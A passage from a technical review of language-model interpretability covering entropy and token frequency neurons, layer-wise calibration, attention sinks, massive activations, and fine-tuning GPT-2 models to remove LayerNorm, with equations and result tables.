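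In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the ratio reached about 0.6 for a group of neurons. Some other neurons in these models had clearly negative ratios, so their effect through frequency had been cancelling some of their other effects. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so the GPT-2 ratios use token frequencies from a 500-million-token sample of similar web text. In Pythia 410M, restoring the component also substantially reduced the effects of five selected neurons.

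In the two Pythia models, ablating token frequency neurons changed the divergence from the corpus frequencies about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, ablating entropy neurons changed it considerably more than ablating token frequency neurons did. A large change in divergence alone therefore doesn't identify a token frequency neuron, because flattening the whole distribution also changes the divergence.

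### Neuron 23.417

Stolfo and colleagues closely examined one of these neurons in Pythia 410M, neuron 417 in layer 23, the last layer. On tokens that the model predicted correctly, the neuron's activity raised the entropy and the loss and moved the prediction closer to the corpus frequencies. Its output has a negative component along $v$, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, even though a neuron that moves predictions toward the corpus frequencies would presumably promote common tokens.

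Their explanation is that the model, on average, favours common tokens even more than their frequencies justify. We can make the condition exact. If we add $t\,v$ to the logits, the divergence changes at the rate

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{model}}}[v]-\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{freq}}}[v]$$

The first term is the average of $v$ under the model's prediction, and the second is its average under the corpus frequencies. When the prediction puts more weight on common tokens than the corpus frequencies do, the rate is positive, and suppressing common tokens brings the prediction closer to the corpus frequencies.

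Suppose three tokens have corpus frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a neuron subtracts $0.5\,v$ from the logits. The table shows the effect when the model gives 94% probability to the most common token, and when it gives 94% to the rarest. The middle token starts at 5% in both cases.

| Token the model favours | Its probability | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 94% → 89% | 0.25 → 0.41 | 0.30 → 0.14 |
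| Rarest | 94% → 96% | 0.25 → 0.18 | 3.03 → 3.76 |

The same output lowers confidence in the first case and raises it in the second, whereas an entropy neuron that increases the scale lowers confidence in both. The finding about neuron 23.417 may therefore depend on the choice of correctly predicted tokens, which could include many common words.

Stolfo and colleagues reran their duplicated-text experiment in Pythia 410M, clipping this neuron's activation during the second copy. Entropy rose, so on repeated text the neuron had instead been making the model more confident. Two of the other five token frequency neurons they studied in this setting behaved the same way. This may be because a model copying a passage is often confident about rare tokens, as in the second row of the table, but the experiment did not separate rare tokens from common ones.

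Liu and colleagues argue that token frequency neurons work by writing along the vector $d$, and that writing in the positive direction raises $\lambda$ and pulls the prediction towards the corpus frequencies. Neuron 23.417 seems to conflict with this rule because it moves predictions towards the frequencies while suppressing common tokens. The condition above explains how it can do both. The two papers also measure different quantities. Stolfo and colleagues measured the neuron's effect on the logits along $v$, while Liu and colleagues measure a vector's component along $d$ before the unembedding. The unembedding stretches some directions more than others, so the two quantities can have opposite signs. Liu and colleagues did not measure either quantity for neuron 23.417.

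### Would they work without normalization?

Suppose we replace the final normalization with a linear map that always divides by the same number, $\bar s$. Changing the activation of a last-layer neuron by $\delta$ then changes the logits by exactly

$$\Delta z=\frac{\delta}{\bar s}\,W'w,$$

where $w$ is the neuron's output vector. For an entropy neuron, $W'w$ is close to zero, so the neuron loses almost all its influence. A token frequency neuron has a $W'w$ with a substantial component along $v$, so it should still work.

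The published ratios don't show how much of the effect would survive, because the frequency test lets the scale vary. A larger scale shrinks all the raw scores, including their component along $v$. If that component has a coefficient $c$, then for small changes

$$\Delta c\;\approx\;\frac{\delta}{s}\,\frac{v\cdot W'w}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\;-\;\frac{\Delta s}{s}\,c$$

Only the first term remains when the scale is constant. With $c=1$, a 5% increase in scale lowers the coefficient by about 0.05 even if the neuron writes nothing along $v$. The first term is not zero for neuron 23.417, whose output has a measured component along $v$, but no published result gives the size of each term.

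No published study appears to have ablated token frequency neurons in an LN-free model. Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium. A first test could repeat the frequency experiment in Pythia 410M with the normalization scale frozen, which would isolate the first term without requiring a retrained model. A test in LN-free GPT-2 should also include the copies that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned with normalization in place, because fine-tuning alone can change a neuron's effect.

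Even if these neurons still work without the normalization, they can't simply replace entropy neurons, because changing the weight of token frequencies can reorder tokens, which rescaling the raw scores can't do. In one school maths problem, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote "There are 4 friends" and then gave a comma a higher probability than "invited", which had 16%. When Liu and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ by 35%, "invited" became the most likely token, and the model then counted the party's host and solved the problem.

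Other parts of the model that favour common tokens should also work without the normalization. One is the LayerNorm bias in GPT-2, because Baroni and colleagues' linear maps keep it. Another is a set of coordinates with unusually large values in the last layer. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that these coordinates favour frequent tokens in models including Pythia 12B, and that ablating them changes how strongly a token's frequency relates to how often the model predicts it.

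### Confidence changes before the last layer

The neurons discussed so far are almost all in the last MLP layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) studied how calibration develops in the earlier layers of Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their main test was MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. After each layer, they passed the residual stream through the final normalization and unembedding, as if the model had stopped there. They measured accuracy, the expected calibration error and the maximum calibration error, which is the gap between accuracy and confidence in the worst bin.

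In Phi-2, accuracy started to rise at layer 22 from the chance level of 25% and levelled off around layer 26. Both calibration errors kept rising until about layer 28, then fell through the last layer, 31, while accuracy hardly changed. The model became overconfident after its answers had settled, and the final layers partly corrected this. The other three models showed similar trends.

Last-layer neurons can't account for the improvement at layers 29 and 30, but those layers may still use normalization. The measurement recomputes the scale after each layer, so a layer that writes a long vector into the null space would lower the measured confidence. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat the measurement with the scale held fixed.

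They did test the null space another way, by rebuilding Phi-2's unembedding without the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of its singular values. Accuracy stayed about the same, and calibration errors rose in some cases and fell in others. This is only weak evidence about entropy neurons, because they affect the scale before the unembedding. Setting tiny singular values to zero only makes an approximate null space exact, and the neurons can still change the scale.

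Joshi and colleagues also averaged the directions in which layers 29 to 31 change Phi-2's residual stream. Adding a small multiple of this average lowered both calibration errors without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The average direction was not confined to the null space, so it could affect the logits directly, but adding a vector also changes the normalization scale. The direction did not carry over to Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B.

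Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters judge whether news articles were real, and found the same late correction in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Llama-3-8B had the best result, with 87% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.016 on one dataset. Rewriting articles in a sensational or emotional style raised the calibration error by 0.22 to 0.40, while neutral rewrites changed it by at most 0.10. The late correction can therefore fail on altered text, although Singh and colleagues could not rule out that the sensational rewrites were simply unfamiliar to the models.

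A late correction could occur whether or not the model is uncertain. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* tracked the probability of the final answer through the layers of five models on 12 datasets, and found largely similar paths for certain and uncertain outputs. Both results would be consistent with late layers lowering confidence on most inputs.

### Confidence stated in words

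All these measurements concern the probabilities a model gives to tokens. If a user asks "How sure are you?" and the model writes a number such as "90", that number is itself a predicted token. Its probability measures how likely the model is to write "90", which is different from how likely its earlier answer is to be right.

Rescaling the logits has little influence on a confidence that the model states as a number. Suppose a model gives "90" a probability of 70% and "60" the other 30%. If an entropy neuron increases the normalization scale by a factor of 1.233, these probabilities become 67% and 33%. A model that always writes the most likely token still states 90, and with sampling, the average stated confidence falls only from 81 to 80.

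Token probabilities can also understate how sure a model is of an answer's meaning, because they are split between wordings that begin with different tokens, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore considers the probability of each meaning. It argues that ordinary next-token training should make these probabilities well calibrated when the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed across meanings. The argument does not extend to models after reinforcement learning, or to models that reason step by step before answering.

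In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible for stated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers took wrong answers with high ratings, substituted the correct answer, and traced which components changed the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. In Qwen, these were mostly MLP layers from layer 24 onwards. In Llama, they included two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several later MLP layers.

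Replacing the activations of the ten highest-ranked components with averages from the corrected prompts lowered the expected calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.49 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, a model that is right a fifth of the time and always states 20% has an error of zero. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In Llama, a milder intervention that shifted the activations instead of replacing them left a larger calibration error (0.06) but gave a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161).

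## How does normalization link oversized tokens to attention sinks?

In many language models, attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. That token's vector usually also has a few coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. Normalization divides the vector by its enormous size, producing nearly the same vector in every text, which heads can learn to find. This happens mainly in the normalization layers before the attention and MLP blocks, not in the final one. The link to the final layer is indirect. In LLaMA2, the oversized vector lies mostly in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output, much like the output of an entropy neuron.

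### Why heads attend to a token they don't need

In an attention head, each position $t$ has a query vector $q_t$, and each position $j$ up to and including $t$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The head computes

$$a_{tj}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_{i\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h}}},\qquad y_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}\,v_j,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights $a_{tj}$ always add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. An induction head has nothing to copy when a text contains no repetition, but it must still put its attention somewhere.

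According to a common explanation, heads put this surplus attention on tokens with little content, called attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, counts a token as a sink only if it receives far more attention than its content justifies. The first token is convenient because it is the only one that every later position can attend to.

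Attending to a sink adds little to a head's output if the sink's value vector is short. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) found in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that the first token's value vector was usually much shorter than the average for the next 15 tokens, especially in middle and later layers. Suppose a sink's score is 6 higher than the scores of 100 other tokens, which are all equal. The sink then receives 80% of the attention. If its value vector is close to zero, the head's output is about a fifth as large as it would be without the sink. Stolfo and colleagues relied on this reduction when they disabled induction heads by forcing them to attend to the first token.

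### From huge coordinates to a fixed key

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the first token becomes a sink in Llama and Qwen models. The process starts in one or two early blocks, usually MLP layers, that write extreme values into a few coordinates. These values are the massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP layer's output in such a coordinate $k$ is approximately

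$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the layer's normalized input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant. Because of the square, an input with three times as large a component along $s$ produces nine times the output. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become huge together and in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token triggers this because it can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's representation towards $s$. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them later in a text, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

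Normalization then makes the token almost constant. Suppose a vector with 4,096 coordinates has one coordinate of 1,000, another of 500, and the rest at about 0.5. Its root mean square is about 17.5, compared with 0.5 for a token without the two huge coordinates. The table shows what RMSNorm does to each token, without the learned weights.

| Coordinate | Oversized token, before | After | Ordinary token, before | After |
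|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1,000 | 57 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second largest | 500 | 29 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each of the others | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 1 |

After normalization, the oversized token's other coordinates are about 35 times smaller than an ordinary token's. A second token with the same two huge coordinates but unrelated values elsewhere would have a cosine similarity of over 0.999 with the first. Doubling the two huge coordinates would hardly change their normalized values, because they already account for almost all of the vector's length.

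Each head computes its keys from these normalized vectors, so an oversized token's key depends on only a few coordinates and hardly varies between texts. Sun and colleagues found that such keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions. In some heads, ordinary tokens' queries lie closer to this key than to other tokens' keys, and those heads have an attention sink.

The massive activations stay in the residual stream until one or more late blocks write values of the opposite sign, largely canceling them before the final normalization. If they remained, they would act like an extremely strong entropy neuron. Making the scale 35 times larger would reduce logits of 5, 3 and 1 to 0.14, 0.09 and 0.03, so the model's prediction after the first token would be almost uniform.

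### The unembedding's smallest directions

Cancedda linked sinks to the unembedding by following the start-of-text token through LLaMA2 13B. In layer 3, counting from zero, the MLP adds a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the "dark" subspace, the 5% of the unembedding's directions with the smallest singular values. The last few layers erase it. Layer 1 adds the corresponding vector in the 7B model, and layers 2 and 8 each add part of it in the 70B model.

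Sun and colleagues traced the massive activations of the 7B and 13B models to the same MLP layers, so the two papers probably describe the same vector. A vector can be both concentrated in a few coordinates and dark if the unembedding has small weights for those coordinates.

To find out what the dark directions do, Cancedda removed directions from the residual stream after one layer at a time and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. Up to about layers 20 to 25, removing directions that were dark in both the embedding and the unembedding raised the loss more than removing random directions did.

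Two further experiments traced most of this harm to the first token. In one, Cancedda swapped the selected parts between tokens at the same position in different texts. Every text starts with the same token, so the swap left the first token unchanged but gave all later tokens content from another text. Sparing the darkest 5% of directions no longer lowered the loss sharply. In the other experiment, Cancedda removed the directions from the first token alone, and sparing the darkest 5% again lowered the loss sharply.

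The model also worked without many other directions as long as it kept the dark ones. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12, but keeping the dark subspace, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Generated text stayed coherent when Cancedda removed 10% to 20% of directions in this way. Removing dark directions often made the model repeat itself, which would make sense if heads that can't use a sink copy too much. But in an example from layer 3, removing random directions also produced repetition, so repetition is weak evidence for this explanation.

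These results don't contradict Xu's finding that such directions also affect the next-token prediction, because Xu intervened on the final hidden state, after the model has largely erased the sink vector.

The reason the sink vector should be dark is less clear. Cancedda points out that whatever a head copies from the sink should interfere as little as possible with the prediction. But each head transforms the sink's vector before adding it to another token, and the result may not be dark. The short value vectors explain the lack of interference more directly.

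Other tokens that attract a lot of attention also have more dark content from about layer 13 onwards, but their vectors are nearly at right angles to the first token's. Cancedda could not determine whether these tokens are sinks too. The experiments covered only LLaMA2 models before instruction tuning.

### Do sinks need massive activations?

To see whether the two phenomena must occur together, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, each with a different form of normalization. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which a sink receives a large part of the attention, usually at least 30%. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

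| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra layer after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra layer after each block, input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic tanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

They conclude that massive activations and sinks occur together because of how standard models are built, not because either depends on the other. The second row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a largest activation of 520 can still be large enough for the mechanism to work. If the other coordinates are about 0.5, one coordinate of 520 makes up 99.6% of the squared length, so normalization would still produce an almost constant vector.

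The dynamic tanh model is better evidence. It replaces normalization with

$$\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta,$$

which treats each coordinate separately, so a large value in one coordinate can't shrink the others. Yet this model had the highest sink ratio, so it must produce sinks in another way.

A model that could have learned sinks without massive activations may still rely on them once it is trained. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models (2026)* tested this in LLaMA-3.2-1B by changing one coordinate of the first token just before the MLP layer that creates the massive activations. At the coordinate's normal value of 8.81, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer. At −7.5 or below, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's share fell to about 46%. The massive activations therefore contribute to the sink but don't account for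 all of it.

In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) compared three models by fixing the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median throughout the network.

| Model | Attention to first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 54.7% → 55.0% | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 64.0% → 71.3% | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% → 4.9% | 3.2 → 14.1 |

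The sink nearly vanished in Llama but survived in GPT-2 and Pythia. Fixing three random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18, so the massive activations must do something important in GPT-2 and Pythia too, even though the sinks in those models don't depend on them.

Li attributes the difference to architecture, since GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm while Llama combines RMSNorm with a different way of encoding positions. But the models also differ in size and training data, and the test used only eight sequences. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, so its heads might recognize the first position from that vector alone. Comparing two models that differ only in their normalization layers would be a better test.

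In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalization kept the first token's size moderate but reduced the sink rate only from 55.3% to 45.3%, which also suggests that the token's size is only part of the explanation.

### Large values as a way to rescale features

In some models, a different kind of outlier affects nearly every token: the same coordinate is unusually large throughout a text. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a residual sink in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. They argue that attention sinks and residual sinks both serve to rescale everything else through a normalization step. A token with a high attention score increases the softmax denominator, which lowers the weights of other tokens. A large coordinate increases the root mean square, which shrinks the other coordinates when they are divided by it.

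After normalization, the model suppresses the large coordinate itself. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, coordinate 304 was large for almost all tokens. Its learned normalization weight fell as low as 0.004, while most other weights were close to 1.

Their inequality shows what this combination achieves. Let $h$ be the vector entering an RMSNorm layer, $m$ its outlier coordinate and $\gamma$ the learned weights. Define

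$$r=\frac{|h_m|}{\lVert h\rVert},\qquad |\gamma_m|\le\epsilon\,\max_i|\gamma_i|.$$

The root mean square of the layer's output then satisfies

$$\mathrm{RMS}\bigl(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\bigr)\;\le\;\max_i|\gamma_i|\,\sqrt{1-r^2+\epsilon^2r^2}.$$

The outlier takes up a share $r^2$ of the normalized vector's fixed squared length. Its small weight $\epsilon$ removes most of that share, leaving mainly the share $1-r^2$ from the other coordinates. If all other weights are 1 and $\epsilon=0.004$, the output's root mean square is 0.87 at $r=0.5$, 0.44 at $r=0.9$ and 0.14 at $r=0.99$. With $\epsilon=1$, the bound would not depend on $r$.

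An entropy neuron relies on the same algebra. If we fold $\gamma$ into the matrix that follows, that matrix maps the outlier coordinate almost to zero, so the coordinate is in effect a null space for the next block. A large value there still shrinks the rest of the block's input.

To test whether models need this rescaling, Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens. Some versions clipped large values in the residual stream. Others added gates, which multiply features by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the input. GatedNorm applies such a gate after normalization:

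$$y'=\mathrm{sigmoid}\bigl(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\bigr)\odot y,$$

where $y$ is the normalized vector. The gate can shrink features directly, without a large value elsewhere.

| Version | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipped at 100 | – | training diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
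| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Dynamic tanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Dynamic tanh with both kinds of gate | 53 | 1.969 |

Clipping large values did the most damage when the model had no gate to replace them. With gated attention, even clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, which suggests the rescaling inside attention matters more for stable training than the residual sinks.

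GatedNorm's improvement could come from the extra flexibility a gate gives the model, so a simpler gate is better evidence that models need rescaling. The simpler gate multiplies the whole vector by a single number per token. It reduced the residual sinks about as much as GatedNorm did, while barely improving the loss. Being able to change the overall size of the features was apparently enough to make the large coordinate unnecessary. However, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain why models need to rescale their features.

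GatedNorm also raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8 in a larger model, which has 24.6 billion parameters and uses 2.7 billion of them per token. When Qiu and colleagues rounded the model's numbers to 4 bits, the version with GatedNorm lost the least accuracy, because large outliers make such rounding less precise.

### Massive activations as a brake on gradients

Chen and colleagues look for the cause in training instead. Training adjusts a model using gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes and which pass backwards through the network. For the value vector at position $s$, the gradient is

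$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output at position $t$. A token that attracts attention from a thousand later positions therefore also collects gradients from all of them. Across models with up to 9 billion parameters, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink.

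RMSNorm weakens the gradient of a long vector as it passes back:

$$\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_y\mathcal{L}\rVert,$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $y$ its output. The output depends only on the direction of $x$, and a small change barely turns a long vector. Doubling the length of $x$ halves the bound. On this account, the first token grows so large during training because its size protects the rest of the network from the concentrated gradient.

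If so, weakening the gradient in another way should make massive activations smaller without removing the sinks. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models in which each value vector $v$ is multiplied by

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C},$$

with $C$ learned for each head. This factor is close to 1 for long vectors and close to 0 for very short ones, so it mainly affects the sink. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, it reduced the median gradient ratio from about 40 to 5.6. The sinks remained, while the first token's activations became clearly smaller. A model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

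The factor also shrinks the values that the model uses for its predictions, which could have caused the effect. A control run therefore altered only the gradients of these values. Massive activations again shrank, and substantial sinks remained. This is strong evidence that gradients influence the size of massive activations, at least in these small models.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, refined the account by removing large coordinates from the sink token one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the token's root mean square stayed almost constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%. So the length of the whole vector weakens the gradient, and no single coordinate is essential. The choice of coordinates also seems accidental, since the sink's three largest coordinates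 did not overlap across three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in random seed.

The gradient bound gives only a minimum size for massive activations, so it can't explain why they stop growing. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay limits them. The peak size was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the decay coefficient, so cutting the decay to a quarter roughly doubles the peak. Sun and colleagues similarly found that removing weight decay raised the largest activation in their 7B model from 3,818 to 12,275. The sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 33.8%, however, so larger massive activations don't necessarily mean more sinks.

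### Where the accounts conflict

The clearest disagreement is over how much removing normalization during training hurts performance. Sun and colleagues obtained slightly lower perplexity with dynamic tanh than with standard normalization. Qiu and colleagues obtained a loss of 2.216 instead of 1.964, which means about 29% higher perplexity.

The learning rate could explain this. Qiu and colleagues' dynamic tanh model without gates trained successfully only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for their standard model and kept the other settings fixed when they changed the normalization. But their model was larger, and larger models usually need lower rates, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Training both designs at several rates and sizes would show whether dynamic tanh is worse in general or only at high learning rates.

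Another result is hard to reconcile with the gradient account. Sun and colleagues trained a model in which only predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 counted toward the loss. The sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, but the largest activation rose tenfold, to 38,470. If massive activations were mainly a response to gradients from sinks, fewer sinks should have made them smaller.

This doesn't refute the gradient account, because the sink ratio only counts heads above a threshold. A few heads with very strong sinks could still concentrate a large gradient on the first token, and changing which predictions count also changes the gradients. Sun and colleagues reported the size of activations but not of gradients. Measuring the gradient ratio in this model would help settle the matter.

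The gradient and rescaling accounts mostly concern different outliers, so they conflict less than they seem to. In Chen and colleagues' control run, massive activations shrank although the values used for prediction stayed the same, which suggests that rescaling features is not the only reason the first token's activations become so large. But a residual sink affects almost every token, and most of those tokens don't collect gradients from the whole text. Qiu and colleagues also found residual sinks in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has a learned substitute for attention sinks and shows neither attention sinks nor massive activations on real tokens.

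Experiments with gated attention can't distinguish between the accounts, because all of them predict the same outcome. A gate lets a head reduce its output directly, without a sink. In Sun and colleagues' 7B model, a gate that depended on the current token's representation reduced the sink ratio to 4.5% and the largest activation to 202. With a gate that didn't depend on the input, they were 42.2% and 1,922. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes (2026)* reports that gating Pythia-410M reduced attention sinks, gradient sinks and massive activations together, with the peak coordinate falling from 643 to 157. Once the sinks are gone, there is less gradient to weaken and less need for a fixed key. Chen and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it left the sinks in place.

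### How this differs from an entropy neuron

Entropy neurons, massive activations and residual sinks all increase a normalization scale, which shrinks the rest of the vector. They do this in different places and with different results.

| | Entropy neurons | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | last MLP layer | from an early layer until near the end | many layers |
| Tokens affected | depends on the text | mostly the first | nearly all |
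| Normalization involved | final | before attention and MLP blocks | before attention and MLP blocks |
| What shrinks | raw scores for the next token | the token's own content | the other features |
| Main effect | less confidence | an almost constant key | smaller input to the next block |

Massive activations also change the normalization scale much more than entropy neurons do. In the earlier example, an entropy neuron raised the scale by 23%, whereas the two huge coordinates in this section's example made it 35 times larger. An entropy neuron is useful because its activation varies with the text, while a massive activation hardly varies, which lets a sink head attend to the same key in every text.

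Entropy neurons in the last MLP layer can't contribute to attention sinks, because no attention layer comes after them. Sinks could still affect entropy neurons, because sinks help determine how much an induction head copies, and induction heads affect how active entropy neurons are. Nobody appears to have tested whether weakening the sinks changes the entropy neurons' activity.

Such a test would have to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Li's intervention on GPT-2 Small raised the loss by 4.5 nats, while ablating one of its entropy neurons typically changes the loss by at most about 0.04 nats. After that much damage, a change in an entropy neuron's activity could simply reflect the model's much worse predictions. Models trained with Chen and colleagues' change to the value vectors would suit part of this question better, because they have smaller massive activations but largely keep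 their sinks and overall performance.

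## What happens to these mechanisms when normalization is removed from a trained model?

When researchers replace all of GPT-2's normalization layers with fixed linear maps, its entropy neurons stop affecting the loss, but most of its attention sinks remain. The replacement almost automatically removes the neurons' effect. It is more informative that the neurons gained no new way to influence predictions during fine-tuning, and that the model's average loss rose only slightly without their effect.

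### Freezing one scale at a time

The replacement keeps LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean and its learned weights and biases, but divides every token's vector by the same number:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over many tokens. If the standard deviation never varied, the replacement would change nothing. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) started from the observation that the standard deviation varies little, except for the first token of an input and the special token that separates documents.

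Even so, freezing all 25 normalization layers of GPT-2 Small at once ruined the model. Its loss stayed far above 20 or stopped being a valid number, and further training didn't repair it. Giving all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have produced a loss of only 10.8. Heimersheim therefore froze the layers gradually while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. The best run had five stages:

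1. Train for 200 steps with all normalization in place.
2. Freeze the normalization before each MLP layer, from the first block to the last, with 20 training steps between freezes.
3. Do the same for the normalization before each attention layer, first where it feeds the queries and keys, then where it feeds the values.
4. Freeze the final normalization.
5. Remove a temporary exception for first tokens and separators, which until then have their own, larger $\bar\sigma$.

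The loss jumped when layers were frozen, sometimes to about 20, but training brought it back down. The run took 1,200 steps of about half a million tokens each.

The first token needs an exception because its vector is unusually long. In the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium, its length is about 3,600. Suppose the other tokens' vectors have a length of 500. LayerNorm would bring all of them to the same length before applying its weights, but one fixed scale suited to the other tokens would leave the first token's vector about seven times too long when it enters the next layer.

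Baroni and colleagues, a group that includes Heimersheim, extended the procedure to GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In the two largest models, the original version failed because the gradients exploded. They made two changes. They kept updating each average during training and fixed it only at the moment of freezing, and they added a second loss that evens out the scale across tokens:

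$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[(\sigma_t-\hat\sigma)^2\bigr]$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token $t$'s vector just before the final normalization. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma_t$ over the current batch, excluding first tokens and separators. The loss still includes these tokens, so it pulls their standard deviations towards the average of the others.

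This added loss made training smoother, but the procedure remained fragile. Freezing the normalization of the value vectors caused the most explosions. Baroni and colleagues also fixed a bug in the earlier handling of the first token, and removal went more smoothly afterward. But dropping the exception for that token at the end of a run still almost always ruined the model.

### What removal costs

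Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a control version of each model for the same number of steps, with normalization in place and without the added loss, to separate the effects of removal from those of extra training. The table gives average losses on the Pile, a large public collection of text and code, after filtering out documents with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| GPT-2 model | Training steps | Final layer frozen at step | Original | Fine-tuned control | LN-free | Increase over control |
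|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 104 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 500 | 188 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| Large | 600 | 534 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| XL | 800 | 722 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

The increase over the original model is larger, at 0.025 to 0.096, but part of it comes from fine-tuning on a different kind of text. On OpenWebText, comparison with the originals instead understates the increase caused by removing normalization. The LN-free models have a loss 0.02 to 0.05 lower than the originals there, because only they were trained on that data. Compared with the controls, their loss on OpenWebText is 0.01 to 0.07 higher.

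The averages leave out one failure on the unfiltered Pile, where three of 10,000 documents raised the LN-free XL model's average loss to 130.

Whether an increase of 0.06 is small depends on the comparison. Heimersheim's best LN-free model had a loss 0.034 above its control on OpenWebText and 0.050 above it on the Pile. Heimersheim estimated, from trends in how loss falls with model size, that 0.05 is roughly the difference in loss between models with 93 million and 117 million parameters. That would be a large increase for a commercial model, but it is far less than the damage from freezing the layers without retraining.

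Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap to the controls, so normalization seems to provide a small benefit that the rest of the network doesn't replace, at least with this procedure. Heimersheim's gap on OpenWebText was half as large for the same model. Heimersheim trained four times as long but also used a different schedule, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

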